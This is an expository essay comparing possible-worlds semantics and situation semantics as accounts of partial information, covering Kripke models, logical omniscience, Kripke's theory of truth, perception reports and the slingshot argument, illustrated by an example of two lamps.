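# Situation semantics and possible-worlds semantics as accounts of partial information

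## What it is to have partial information

An agent has partial information when it knows some things about the world and not others, as nearly every agent does. Someone who hears clucking behind a fence knows that there is a hen in the yard but may have no idea whether there is also a dog. A theory of knowledge has to represent both what that person knows and what they don't. Possible-worlds semantics and situation semantics are theories of meaning, knowledge and information that grew out of logic and the philosophy of language. Both use mathematical models, but they disagree about how to describe partial information.

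In possible-worlds semantics, a possible world is a complete way things might be, which settles every question the theorist's model can express. An agent with partial information cannot tell which world is the actual one, so the theory describes the agent by an information range, the set of worlds that the agent's information leaves open. Learning removes worlds from this set. In an example by the logician Johan van Benthem, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014), a waiter brings an espresso and a soda to a table for two and asks who ordered the soda. The reply removes one of two possibilities, so the waiter also knows who gets the espresso. Saul Kripke, an American logician and philosopher, gave worlds their standard mathematical form in work on necessity and possibility published from 1959 on. Jaakko Hintikka, a Finnish philosopher and logician,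 used them to analyse knowledge and belief in a 1962 book.

Situation semantics starts from the parts of the world that agents encounter. A situation is a limited part of reality, such as a room during a particular minute, and it settles some questions and leaves others open. Perry (1998), in *Semantics, situation*, considers whether a dog named Jackie broke her leg at a certain time. The situation in the place where Jackie then was settles this, without reference to the rest of the universe. The logician Jon Barwise and the philosopher John Perry founded the approach. Its first full statement was *Situations and Attitudes* (Barwise and Perry 1983), which holds that the situations people perceive and take part in "are always limited".

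According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Situations in Natural Language Semantics*, theorists disagree about what situations and possible worlds are. Some take situations to be structures made up of individuals and relations, while others take them to be particular things in their own right.

### Two lamps

Ann stands in a hall and sees that its lamp is lit. Call the statement that the hall lamp is lit *p*. She cannot see the cellar, where Ben is looking at another lamp. Call the statement that the cellar lamp is lit *q*. As it happens, both lamps are lit. With two lamps there are four complete states:

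| World | Hall lamp | Cellar lamp |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | lit | lit |
| w2 | lit | dark |
| w3 | dark | lit |
| w4 | dark | dark |

What Ann sees excludes w3 and w4, so her information range is {w1, w2}. Ben's is {w1, w3}. If they pool their information, only w1 remains.

These worlds are complete only in a limited sense, since they settle whether each lamp is lit and nothing else, not even the colour of the walls. In a 1969 passage reproduced in *Notes to Epistemic Logic* (Rendsvig, Symons and Wang 2023), Hintikka explains that the relevant worlds are those "which we can distinguish in the part of language we use". A world in a model therefore often settles very little, but it counts as a world because it settles every question that can be asked in the model's vocabulary.

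The situation theorist describes Ann by the scene in front of her. In the notation of Barwise and Perry, that scene contains one relevant item of information:

lit, hall lamp; yes

The item gives a property, a thing, and a "yes" or "no" for whether the thing has the property. Later writers call such items infons, and a situation supports an infon when the infon holds in it. The scene in the hall supports no infon about the cellar lamp, whether "yes" or "no".

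| | Possible worlds | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| Description of Ann | the set {w1, w2} | one item: lit, hall lamp; yes |
| Hall lamp | lit in both worlds | "yes" |
| Cellar lamp | lit in w1, dark in w2 | no item |
| After Ben calls up that his lamp is lit | the set {w1} | two items, with "lit, cellar lamp; yes" added |

As Ann learns more, the set of worlds shrinks and the list of items grows. In an example this small, the two descriptions give the same information, and a reader could translate either into the other.

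Suppose the electrician wired the lamps so that the hall lamp cannot be lit while the cellar lamp is dark. Then w2 is impossible. If the theorist removes w2 from the model, Ann's information range shrinks to {w1}, and in the theory she counts as knowing that the cellar lamp is lit, even if she has never thought about the wiring. The waiter example relies on a similar assumption. Its model contains no world in which one customer ordered both drinks, so the waiter counts as knowing that nobody did.

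A careful possible-worlds theorist can avoid the unwanted result by making the wiring one of the things that worlds settle. Independent wiring allows four states of the lamps and linked wiring allows three, which makes seven worlds. Ann, who sees a lit hall lamp and knows nothing of the wiring, cannot exclude three of them:

- independent wiring, both lamps lit
- independent wiring, hall lamp lit and cellar lamp dark
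- linked wiring, both lamps lit

The cellar is dark in one of these worlds, so Ann does not know *q*. Once she learns that the wiring links the lamps, only one world remains, and she knows *q*.

In situation semantics, the scene in the hall still contains only one item. The wiring is represented separately, as a regularity connecting one type of situation (hall lamp lit) with another (cellar lamp lit). Barwise and Perry call such a regularity a constraint. It allows the scene in the hall to carry information about the cellar, but Ann can use that information only if she is sensitive to the constraint. Both theories can therefore describe Ann whether or not she knows the wiring. To represent her ignorance, the possible-worlds theorist has to include worlds where the wiring is different, while the situation theorist has to explain what a constraint is and what it means to be sensitive to one.

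### Knowledge, belief and open questions

In the possible-worlds account, Ann knows a statement when it is true in every world in her information range. She knows *p*, because the hall lamp is lit in both w1 and w2. She does not know *q*, because the cellar lamp is dark in w2. Accurate information never excludes the actual world, so that world is always in her range, and whatever she knows is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) presents this as a principle most philosophers accept.

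The set of worlds that fits a person's beliefs, unlike the set that fits her knowledge, need not contain the actual world. Suppose that the lamps are wired independently and that the cellar lamp, this time, is dark. Ann wrongly assumes that one switch controls both lamps, and concludes that the cellar lamp is lit. The only world that fits her beliefs is w1, but the actual world is w2. She has seen only the hall, so her information range is still {w1, w2}. A theorist therefore needs separate sets of worlds to describe her knowledge and her beliefs. If the cellar lamp had been lit, Ann's belief would have been true, but she still would not have known it, because nothing she had seen excluded w2.

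Barwise and Perry illustrate the gap between belief and fact with a camper, Melanie, who yells that a bear is coming. Her listeners learn something about Melanie and, if she is right, something about bears. If she turns out to be very short-sighted and to have seen a large dog at the edge of the camp, they were wrong about the bear but right about what she believed. That belief also explains why she has just climbed a tree.

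Lacking information is easy to confuse with having negative information. "Ann does not know that the cellar lamp is lit" is true when her range is {w1, w2}, and it would also be true if she had gone down and found the lamp dark, which would leave only w2. "Ann knows that the cellar lamp is not lit" is true only in the second case. With K for "Ann knows that", the first sentence is ¬K*q* and the second is K¬*q*.

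Situation semantics marks the difference inside the description itself. Barwise and Perry treat a type of situation as a partial function, a rule that gives some questions the answer "yes", some the answer "no", and others no answer at all. In one of their examples the dog Molly barks and the dog Jackie does not:

barks, Molly; yes
barks, Jackie; no

If a situation has no entry for whether Molly is hungry, it does not follow that she isn't. A situation can therefore fail to support an item of information either because the item is false or because the situation leaves it open. The entry on logic and information in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a situation in which Mary buys cheese at the local market. This situation does not support the item that Mary did not buy cheese, because she did. It also does not support the item that Armstrong landed on the Moon, although he did,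 because Armstrong has no part in what goes on at the market.

Possible-worlds models have an advantage in describing Ann's awareness of her own ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic logic gives a case like that of the two lamps. Zoe can hear but not see a yard, the hen in it always clucks, and the dog, if there is one, never barks. There are again four worlds, and Zoe cannot exclude two of them. In both, she does not know whether there is a dog. Since knowledge is defined as truth in every world she cannot exclude, she knows that she does not know. The same holds for Ann and the cellar. The single item "lit, hall lamp; yes" concerns only the lamp, so a situation theorist who wants to describe Ann's awareness of the gap needs a further situation that includes her and her state of mind.

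### What follows from what

A conclusion follows logically from a premise when the premise cannot be true and the conclusion false. In possible-worlds semantics, this means that there is no world where the premise is true and the conclusion is false. "The hall lamp is lit or the cellar lamp is lit" follows from *p*. So does "the cellar lamp is lit or it is not", because it is true in every world and so follows from anything. Ann therefore counts as knowing it. By the same reasoning, she counts as knowing every logical truth and every consequence of what she knows, however long the proof. Philosophers call this result logical omniscience, and it is plainly false as a description of people.

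*Critical Study*, the Swedish philosopher Sten Lindström's long review of the 1983 book, sets out several definitions of when a conclusion follows from a premise. These definitions agree for complete and consistent worlds but differ for partial situations. On a strong definition, every situation that makes the premise true must make the conclusion true, and every situation that makes the conclusion false must make the premise false. A weaker definition requires only that no situation make the premise true and the conclusion false.

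The scene in the hall makes *p* true but settles nothing about the cellar. An "or" statement is true in a situation only if one of its halves is, so the scene does not make "*q* or not *q*" true. By the strong definition, then, "*q* or not *q*" does not follow from *p*. It does follow by the weaker definition, provided that we exclude incoherent situations, those that make some statement both true and false, since only such a situation could make "*q* or not *q*" false. The strong definition suits someone who wants Ann's information to concern only the hall. Someone who thinks that anybody is entitled to assert a logical truth will find it odd that Ann needs information about the cellar to assert this one.

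### The hall, what Ann knows, what she believes, and the model

Much confusion in this subject comes from failing to distinguish between a part of the world, an agent's information about it, the content of a belief, and the theorist's description of all three.

A person can single out a situation without having full information about it. The hall is a part of the world with a temperature, a floor and perhaps a mouse behind the skirting board, and Ann may have noticed none of these. People who wonder whether the local market is open have a definite situation in mind but lack a fact about it.

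The information Ann has to go on need not match the scene around her. It leaves out the mouse, and after Ben calls up the stairs it includes the cellar, which she has never seen. The hall itself has not changed. The growing list in the table above records Ann's information, while the scene around her still settles nothing about the cellar lamp.

The content of a belief is what the believer takes to be so, and it is true or false depending on how things are. It differs from the believer's state of mind. In an example from Lindström, Jon and John both believe that a bear is coming towards Jon. Jon would say "towards me" and John would say "towards him". Their beliefs have the same content, but the two men are in different states of mind, which may explain why they behave differently.

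Finally, the set {w1, w2} and the list "lit, hall lamp; yes" are mathematical objects that the theorist uses, and Ann need not have either in her head. Barwise and Perry stress this point by distinguishing real situations, which people see and which cause things to happen, from abstract situations, which are sets of items that theorists use to classify the real ones. They compare this to measurement, where the metric system assigns numbers to bodies but the numbers are not parts of the bodies.

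An abstract situation can fit the world to different degrees. Barwise and Perry call it *factual* if everything in it is correct, and *actual* if it matches some real situation exactly. The one-item list for the hall is factual but not actual, since it omits the floor and the mouse. A list containing "lit, cellar lamp; no" is not factual if the cellar lamp is lit. The theory needs such incorrect lists to represent false statements and beliefs, since no real situation corresponds to them.

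Possible worlds raise the same issue, but using w2 to describe Ann does not commit anyone to a second cellar somewhere else where the lamp is dark. The American philosopher David Lewis did hold that other worlds are as concrete as this one, whereas Barwise and Perry accept only other ways this one world might have been. The calculation of what Ann knows is the same on either view. The worlds approach also did not begin with worlds that were complete in every respect. According to the critic Baker, whom Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology* quotes, Hintikka's "model sets" were only partial descriptions of worlds, large enough to show that a state of affairs is possible.

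## Knowledge as truth in all accessible worlds, 1959 to 1975

Ann's information range, the set {w1, w2}, represents what she knows about the lamps but not what she knows about Ben. Whether she knows that Ben can tell if his lamp is lit depends on what he could rule out in both w1 and w2, since for all she knows either may be the actual world. A theorist therefore has to specify a range for each person at each world. The accessibility relation, which does this, came out of work on necessity.

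### From necessity to knowledge

Modal logic in the strict sense is the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly". The American philosopher C. I. Lewis began its modern study in 1912, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modern Origins of Modal Logic*, and by 1932 he had set out five systems of axioms, S1 to S5. The systems differ on, for example, whether whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary. Logicians could derive theorems in each system but had no agreed account of necessity that explained the differences. Leibniz had thought of a necessary truth as one true in all possible worlds, and Perry, in *Semantics, Possible-Worlds*, credits Rudolf Carnap with bringing this idea into logic in the 1940s.

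According to Antonelli's *Kripke's Modal Logic* (2018), a model in Kripke's first paper on modal logic, published in 1959, consists of a set of worlds, one of which is the actual world. A sentence is necessary when it is true in all of them. Each world is an assignment of truth values to the basic sentences, so no two worlds agree on all of them. This version suits S5, the strongest of Lewis's systems, but not the weaker ones.

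Kripke (1963), in *Semantical Analysis of Modal Logic I*, made two changes. He separated worlds from truth values, so that different worlds could agree on every basic sentence. He also added a relation between worlds, which he read as "possible relative to", and counted a sentence as necessary in a world if it is true in every world possible relative to that one. Perry shows why the relation is useful with the example of a world that has all our laws of physics and one more, that no golf ball travels over 200 yards. That world is physically possible relative to ours because it obeys our laws, but ours is not physically possible relative to it because ours breaks the extra law.

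Both of these papers concern necessity. Hintikka's 1962 book applied the idea to knowledge and belief. In Perry's summary, the worlds in an agent's information range are the agent's "epistemic alternatives". Hintikka had presented possible-worlds models of his own in seminars around Boston in 1958 and 1959, and Kripke acknowledged in a footnote that Hintikka had discovered a similar method. The notes from those seminars are lost. The historian Jack Copeland, whom Antonelli quotes, thinks it unclear which of the two men first had a full proof that the axioms and the models match. Logicians nevertheless call the models Kripke models.

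### Kripke models

A Kripke model for a group of agents has three parts, which van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, define as follows:

- a non-empty set of worlds
- for each agent i, an accessibility relation Rᵢ, which leads from each world to the worlds that i cannot rule out there
- a valuation, which makes each basic sentence either true or false at each world

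The rules for "not" and "and" are the familiar ones. "Not *A*" is true at a world when *A* is false there, and "*A* and *B*" is true when both halves are. The rule for knowledge is:

Kᵢ*A* is true at w if and only if *A* is true at every world v to which Rᵢ leads from w.

The rule for knowledge is Kripke's rule for necessity, with an accessibility relation Rᵢ for each agent i. The agent's information range at w is the set of worlds accessible from w under Rᵢ.

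Nothing so far guarantees that K behaves like knowledge. If an agent's relation led nowhere from w, every sentence would be true at all of the (non-existent) accessible worlds, and the agent would count as knowing everything, contradictions included. Theorists therefore impose conditions on the relation, and each condition makes a principle about knowledge true:

| Condition on the relation | Principle | In words |
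|---|---|---|
| Serial: from every world it leads to at least one world | K*A* → ¬K¬*A* | the agent never knows both a statement and its denial |
| Reflexive: from every world it leads back to that same world | K*A* → *A* | whatever the agent knows is true |
| Transitive: if it leads from w to v and from v to u, it leads from w to u | K*A* → KK*A* | the agent knows what she knows |
| Euclidean: if it leads from w to v and from w to u, it leads from v to u | ¬K*A* → K¬K*A* | the agent knows what she does not know |

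The reasoning is similar in each case. For transitivity, suppose that Ann knows *A* at w. Let v be any world she cannot rule out at w, and u any world she could not rule out at v. By transitivity she cannot rule out u at w, so *A* is true at u. This holds for every such u, so she knows *A* at v. That holds for every such v, so at w she knows that she knows *A*. Kripke had matched conditions with axioms in this way for necessity, where transitivity corresponds to the principle that "what is possibly possible is possible".

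Theorists of knowledge have usually required the accessibility relation to be reflexive, transitive and Euclidean. Such a relation divides the worlds into separate groups, and the agent cannot tell apart the worlds within a group. For belief, theorists commonly replace the reflexive condition with the serial one, which allows people to believe falsehoods but not contradictions.

### What Ann knows about Ben

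Ann cannot tell apart worlds that agree on *p* (the hall lamp is lit), and Ben cannot tell apart worlds that agree on *q* (the cellar lamp is lit). Their ranges at each world are:

| World | Ann's range | Ben's range | Ann knows | Ben knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1: both lit | {w1, w2} | {w1, w3} | hall lit | cellar lit |
| w2: only hall lit | {w1, w2} | {w2, w4} | hall lit | cellar dark |
| w3: only cellar lit | {w3, w4} | {w1, w3} | hall dark | cellar lit |
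| w4: both dark | {w3, w4} | {w2, w4} | hall dark | cellar dark |

The actual world is w1. Ann's knowledge about Ben depends on his entries in the two worlds that she cannot rule out, w1 and w2. At w1 he knows that the cellar lamp is lit, and at w2 he knows that it is dark. So Ann does not know that Ben knows *q*, but she does know that he knows *whether* *q*. At both worlds, Ben's range contains a world where the hall lamp is lit and one where it is dark, so Ann also knows that he cannot tell whether the hall lamp is lit.

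Ann and Ben each know that at least one lamp is lit, because each sees a lit lamp. But Ann does not know that Ben knows this, because she cannot rule out w2. At w2 Ben would see a dark lamp and could not rule out w4, where both lamps are dark.

### Learning and false belief

Now a caretaker shouts through the house that at least one lamp is lit. Ann and Ben both hear, and each knows that the other hears. To model this, the theorist deletes w4. At w1 their ranges are still {w1, w2} and {w1, w3}, so neither has learned anything new about the lamps. But Ann has learned that Ben knows at least one lamp is lit, because he now knows it in both w1 and w2.

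She has also lost some knowledge. Before the shout, she knew that Ben could not tell whether the hall lamp was lit. After it, Ben would infer that the hall lamp was lit if he saw that the cellar lamp was dark. Ann cannot rule out that he saw this, so she no longer knows that he is ignorant about the hall lamp, although at w1 he still is.

Logicians call a sentence persistent if, once settled, it stays settled as information grows. "Ann knows that the hall lamp is lit" stays true after any truthful announcement, but "Ann knows that Ben cannot tell whether it is lit" may not. If Ben shouts that his lamp is lit, the theorist deletes w2 as well. Ann's range shrinks to {w1}, so she knows the state of both lamps and knows once again that Ben cannot tell whether the hall lamp is lit. According to *Saul Kripke 1940–2022*, Kripke published nothing further on modal logic after 1965. Others worked out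 the logic of such announcements.

Modeling Ann's mistake about the switch, with w2 as the actual world, requires a second relation, for belief. In the original model of four worlds, this relation leads from w1 and w2 only to w1, and from w3 and w4 only to w4. It is not reflexive, since it does not lead from w2 back to w2. Ben knows at w1 that the cellar lamp is lit, so at w2 Ann also believes that he knows it is lit, when in fact he is looking at a dark lamp.

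This case casts doubt on the Euclidean condition for knowledge. Ann's knowledge range at w2 is still {w1, w2}, so she does not know *q*, and by the Euclidean condition she knows that she does not know it. She doesn't know *q* at w1 either, and w1 is the only world that fits her beliefs. So in this model Ann believes that the cellar lamp is lit and also believes that she does not know this. But most people who take something for granted think they know it. To model such a person, a theorist can add a world v in which one switch really does control both lamps and Ann knows that it does. At w2 she cannot rule out v, but at v she could rule out w2. If her belief relation now leads from w2 to v, she believes that she knows *q*, and she does not know that she doesn't know it. Her knowledge relation is still reflexive and transitive but no longer Euclidean.

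### Whose view the model takes

The theorist draws up one set of worlds in advance for both Ann and Ben, specifies which worlds are accessible to each person from each world, and decides which world is actual. At w1, Ann has ruled out w3 and w4. But the finding that she knows Ben to be ignorant about the hall depended on w4, because Ben could not rule out w4 at w2. A sentence about Ann's knowledge can therefore depend on worlds that Ann has excluded. In this theory, an agent's view is partial because it is part of something complete that the theorist has already described.

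The theorist's assumptions also become the agents' knowledge. In all four worlds Ann sees the hall lamp and Ben sees the cellar lamp, so both know this arrangement, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out the same feature in another four-world model of the same shape. Alice is to interview Bob at a coffeehouse, and ten minutes beforehand each is supposed to know only whether he or she will be on time. In the model they know much more, including what kind of thing the other knows.

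Suppose Ann is unsure whether Ben has opened the cellar door. The theorist has to add a copy of each of the four worlds, and in the copies the door is shut and Ben sees nothing. In the copy of w1 both lamps are lit, but Ben does not know it. Ann cannot rule out this copy, so she no longer knows that Ben knows whether *q*. The two worlds agree on both lamps and differ only in what Ben knows. Kripke's 1959 models did not allow such a pair, but his 1963 models did.

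The enlarged model has its own assumptions, such as that Ben knows which lamp Ann sees. A theorist can remove these by adding more worlds, but everyone in the model will know whatever is true throughout the resulting set. The theorist need not think that anyone has the complete view. Perry stresses that for the logician's purposes worlds are just indices, labels at which sentences are true or false. When computer scientists use the same models to reason about programs, the worlds are states of a machine, and later work on distributed computing built the worlds out of the agents' own local states. The complete view may be only a convenience of description, but the definition of knowledge requires it, because an agent's range is defined as a subset of the whole.

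### Why agents know every consequence

Logical omniscience follows from the rule for K in a few steps. Take any agent, any model and any world w in it.

1. Let *A* be a logical truth, which means that it is true at every world of every model. It is then true at every world the agent cannot rule out at w. By the rule for K, the agent knows *A*.
2. Suppose the agent knows *A* and knows "if *A* then *B*". Both are true at every world she cannot rule out. At any such world *B* must be true as well, by the ordinary rule for "if". So she knows *B*.
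3. Suppose *B* follows from premises *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, all of which she knows, by a proof of any length. Then "if *A*₁, then if *A*₂, and so on, then *B*" is a logical truth, and by step 1 she knows it. Applying step 2 once for each premise shows that she knows *B*.

An agent who knows a sentence also knows every other sentence true at exactly the same worlds, because the rule for K depends only on where a sentence is true. Perry applies this to mathematics. Every mathematical truth, including "7 + 5 = 12", is true in every world. If a proposition is the set of worlds where it is true, there is only one necessary proposition, and Elwood, who knows that 7 + 5 = 12, knows all of mathematics.

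None of the steps uses any condition on the accessibility relation, so the argument still works without the Euclidean condition, or with no conditions at all, and it applies equally to belief. Ann, who is wrong about the switch, believes every logical consequence of her mistaken belief. The steps rely on two assumptions: K depends only on truth at the accessible worlds, and the ordinary rules for "not", "and" and "if" hold at each of those worlds. Attempts since the 1980s to describe imperfect reasoners have had to change one or the other.

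As Antonelli explains, Kripke introduced "non-normal" worlds in 1965, at which no sentence beginning with "necessarily" is true, to model some of the weaker systems of necessity. These worlds also block step 1. But if "necessarily" is read as "the agent knows that", an agent at such a world knows nothing, not even that a lamp is lit or not lit. Non-normal worlds therefore do not help describe someone who can follow a short proof but not a long one.

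Some theorists accept the result as an idealisation. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues assume in one of their examples that "all agents can do perfect reasoning". K then describes the information an agent has, whether or not she has worked out what follows from it. That reading is reasonable for the waiter with two drinks, who can draw the conclusion at once. For Elwood, it leaves out the knowledge gained by working out consequences, which is what mathematicians try to acquire.

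### Stages of growing information

In 1965 Kripke published a semantics for intuitionistic logic, with models whose points need not settle every statement. Intuitionists hold that a person is entitled to assert a statement only when she has a proof of it. They do not accept "*A* or not *A*" in general, because some statements have been neither proved nor refuted. As Antonelli explains, the models resemble those for necessity, with a set of points and a reflexive and transitive relation, but the points represent stages of information. One stage leads to another if, as far as anyone knows at the first, they may later get enough information to reach the second. Kripke adds the condition that a basic sentence verified at one stage remains verified at every later one. If we have a proof of *A* now, he explains, "we can accept A as proved in any later situation".

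"*A* or *B*" is verified at a stage only if one of its halves is. "Not *A*" is verified only if *A* is verified neither at that stage nor at any stage that can follow it. "If *A* then *B*" is verified if *B* is verified at every stage from there on at which *A* is verified.

Let s0 be the stage at which Ann has seen only the hall. From there she may go down and find the cellar lamp lit (s1) or dark (s2). All three stages verify *p*, and only s1 verifies *q*. At s0 "not *q*" is not verified either, because s1 may still come, so "*q* or not *q*" is not verified there. It is verified at s1, where *q* is verified, and at s2, where "not *q*" is verified because *q* no longer can be. The scene in the hall gave the same result, whereas in the four-world model Ann knows "*q* or not *q*" without looking.

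In these models every sentence is persistent. If "not *A*" is verified at a stage, for example, no stage that can follow verifies *A*. Any stage that can follow a later stage can also follow the earlier one, by transitivity, so "not *A*" stays verified. The language therefore has no sentence meaning "*q* has not been verified yet", which would be true at s0 and false at s1. "Not *q*" makes the stronger claim that *q* will never be verified.

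The stages are partial, but the theorist still has a complete view of their arrangement. Leaving s1 out of the model makes "not *q*" verified at s0, although Ann has not been near the cellar. Deleting w2 likewise made her "know" that the cellar lamp was lit. In Barwise and Perry's later theory, a situation that counts against *q* contains its own "no", regardless of what other situations there are.

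### A partly defined truth predicate

Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, addressed a different kind of gap. A sentence that calls itself false is true if and only if it is false. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that a language in which every predicate is definitely true or false of everything cannot contain its own truth predicate. The standard response was a hierarchy of languages, each with a word for truth in the one below. Kripke objected that English has only one word "true", and that speakers who call each other liars do not know which level they are speaking at.

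Kripke's alternative lets "true" be partly defined. Its interpretation is a pair of sets with no members in common, the sentences it is true of and the things it is false of, and it is undefined for everything else. An "or" sentence is true if at least one half is true, false if both halves are false, and otherwise undefined. The construction begins with "true" undefined everywhere. "Snow is white" does not contain the word, so it already has a truth value, and at the next stage "true" applies to it. If a newspaper printed that sentence, "some sentence in this newspaper is true" now becomes true, and at the stage after that, "true" applies to this second sentence too. The stages continue through infinitely many and beyond, and a sentence that has received a truth value never loses it, which is another case of persistence. Eventually a stage adds nothing new, and Kripke calls this a fixed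 point. A sentence is "grounded" if it has a truth value in the smallest fixed point.

The sentence "this sentence is true" is not grounded, but it is true at some larger fixed points and false at others. The liar sentence has no truth value at any fixed point, and Kripke calls such sentences paradoxical. Whether a sentence is paradoxical can depend on ordinary facts. Suppose Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false, and Nixon asserts that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. If Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are evenly split between true and false, and Jones has said nothing else on the subject, both statements are paradoxical. Otherwise Jones's remark may be unproblematic.

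Ann's information has a gap because she does not know whether the cellar lamp is lit or dark, which she could find out by looking. The liar sentence lacks a truth value even though there is nothing to find out. Kripke uses "undefined" for sentences that fail to express any proposition. He insists that it is not a third truth value and that he is not proposing a change in logic.

The complete view is hard to avoid here too. On Kripke's account the liar sentence is not true, but speakers of the language cannot truly say so in it, because "the liar sentence is not true" is as undefined there as the liar itself. The theorist says it in the richer language used to describe the stages. Kripke admits that this may be a weakness, and he doubts that anyone can construct a language that can express everything.

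Kripke also sketches how to combine the two kinds of model by giving "true" a partial interpretation at each possible world. He notes that the method would extend to belief and similar attitudes if one treated them like necessity, as Hintikka had. He thinks that "such a treatment involves considerable philosophical difficulties", but does not explain why there.

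## Perception, subject matter and self-location: the case against worlds, 1979 to 1983

During the 1970s the worlds approach spread from necessity and knowledge to ordinary English. The American logician Richard Montague gave English nouns, verbs and adverbs meanings built from possible worlds, and a small group of linguists took up his method. Barwise and Perry came to distrust it for different reasons. By their account, Barwise was studying how English speakers report what they see, while Perry had set out to write a book on personal identity and got stuck on self-knowledge. In 1980 they noticed that their separate seminars at Stanford had both ended with the same argument, which seemed to rule out what each wanted to say. They planned to answer it in a joint paper during the week between terms, but the work grew into a theory that occupied them for three years.

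### Seeing a scene

Barwise (1981), in *Scenes and other situations*, concentrated on a small difference in English grammar:

- Beryl saw Meryl feed the animals.
- Beryl saw that Meryl fed the animals.

"Beryl saw Meryl feed the animals" and "Beryl saw that Meryl fed the animals" can each be true only if Meryl fed the animals, but only the second tells us what Beryl recognised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Beryl seeing Meryl sprinkle a white powder on Cheryl's dinner. If the powder was a deadly poison, then Beryl saw Meryl sprinkle a deadly poison on the dinner, whatever Beryl took it to be. It does not follow that she saw *that* Meryl was sprinkling poison.

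The obvious possible-worlds treatment of "Beryl saw Meryl feed the animals" lets "Meryl feed the animals" contribute the set of worlds where she feeds them, and lets "saw" relate Beryl to that set. Barwise and Perry object with an example in which Melanie saw Jim eat an anchovy while Sarah was nowhere in view. In every world Sarah either eats a pickle or doesn't, so "Jim eat an anchovy" is true in exactly the same worlds as "Jim eat an anchovy, and Sarah either eat a pickle or not eat one". The two phrases therefore contribute the same set, and the treatment implies that Melanie saw Sarah either eat a pickle or not eat one, although she did not see Sarah at all.

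The mistake has the same source as logical omniscience, but a theorist cannot excuse it as an idealisation, because no amount of reasoning would make Sarah visible. For other attitudes, Barwise and Perry admit they have no equally decisive case. They only ask why someone who knows that Jim ate an anchovy should also know that Fred Lynn, a baseball player she has never heard of, either plays center field for the Red Sox or does not.

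On Barwise's analysis, the first sentence about Beryl is true if Beryl saw a situation that supports "Meryl feed the animals". The scene in front of Melanie contains Jim and the anchovy but settles nothing about Sarah, so it does not support the longer phrase. Also on this analysis, whatever a person sees is part of the real world, so if Ralph saw Mary not serve Bill, he did not see her serve Bill. The inference from what someone saw to what is the case fails only for sentences that are not persistent. For example, Alice may see no one walk on the road because she sees only one stretch of it, while people are walking further along.

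Two replies appeared in 1983, from Higginbotham, in *The logic of perceptual reports*, and from Vlach, in *On situation semantics for perception*. Both held that events could do the work of situations. Higginbotham built on the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who had argued in 1967 that sentences about actions say that an event of a certain kind took place. On this view "Russell sees someone leave" has the form

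∃e∃x (leave(x, e) ∧ see(Russell, e)),

which says that there is an event e and a person x such that e is a leaving by x and Russell sees e. Zucchi (2015), in *Events and Situations*, explains how Barwise's results follow. If Russell sees an event of the philosopher G. E. Moore getting shaved, there is such an event, so Moore gets shaved. Since Moore wrote *Principia Ethica*, the same event is one of the author of *Principia Ethica* getting shaved. And every leaving is a leaving by somebody in particular, so if Russell sees someone leave, there is someone whom he sees leave. The unwanted report about Sarah does not follow either, because Melanie saw no event in which Sarah took part.

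According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barwise's peers concluded that perception reports did not need situations. Later examples made this less clear. Davidson held that when Buck shoots Ed by pulling a trigger, the pulling and the shooting are one event. On this view, a passer-by on a dark street who sees Buck pull the trigger but cannot see Ed has seen Buck shoot Ed. Barwise and Perry avoid this result because the two descriptions require different items of information. Zucchi notes that an event theorist can also avoid it by treating the pulling and the shooting as two events.

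In a harder case, Brutus leaves a house once, with a knife hidden under his coat, while Poppaea watches. Davidson treats "with a knife" as a further description of the same leaving. On his account, Poppaea therefore saw Brutus leave with a knife hidden under his coat, although she saw no knife. Some philosophers accept this as true but misleading. Situation semantics has the opposite problem. If the secretary saw Nixon hide a letter, and in hiding it he tampered with evidence, she presumably saw him tamper with evidence. But "hide" and "tamper" express different relations, so a situation that supports the first description need not support the second.

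Schubert (2000), in *The Situations We Talk about*, prefers situations for another reason. Davidson attaches events to single predicates, whereas a situation can be attached to a sentence of any complexity. None of this supports the original worlds treatment, since both sides take "saw" to relate a person to something that happened, not to a set of worlds. The event theorists object to Barwise's further claim that the thing seen has to be a situation in his sense.

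### The slingshot

Both seminars had closed with an argument about what sentences stand for, which Barwise and Perry named the slingshot. The German logician Gottlob Frege held that a sentence stands for its truth value, so all true sentences stand for the same thing. The slingshot seems to prove him right in a few lines, but Barwise and Perry wanted a sentence to stand for the situations it describes. The teaching notes *The Slingshot* trace the name to David's victory over Goliath with a simple weapon, and list Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel, W. V. Quine and Davidson among those who used the argument.

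Let *p* be "the hall lamp is lit" and *q* "the cellar lamp is lit", and suppose both are true. For any sentence A, let δA be the description

the x such that (x = 1 and A) or (x = 0 and not A).

If A is true, δA picks out the number 1, and if A is false it picks out 0. The argument assumes that sentences true in the same worlds stand for the same thing. It also assumes that swapping one term for another that picks out the same object does not change what a sentence stands for. Then each line below stands for the same thing as the line before it:

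1. *p*
2. δ*p* = 1 (true in the same worlds as *p*)
3. δ*q* = 1 (δ*p* and δ*q* both pick out the number 1)
4. *q* (true in the same worlds as line 3)

The argument does not depend on the sentences being about lamps, and when *p* and *q* are both false, the same steps work with descriptions that pick out 0. So any two sentences with the same truth value stand for the same thing.

Barwise and Perry point out that the view that an embedded sentence contributes only its truth value fits ordinary speech badly. On that view, if "Henry made Mary move" is true, any other true sentence could replace "Mary move", and it would follow that Henry made Hitler invade Poland.

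Partial situations block the step from line 1 to line 2. In Lindström's example, a situation in which John walks need not contain any numbers. Similarly, the scene in the hall makes *p* true but contains no number 1, so it does not make "δ*p* = 1" true. The two sentences hold in the same complete worlds but not in the same situations, so a situation theorist has no reason to think they stand for the same thing. The step from line 3 to line 4 fails in the same way.

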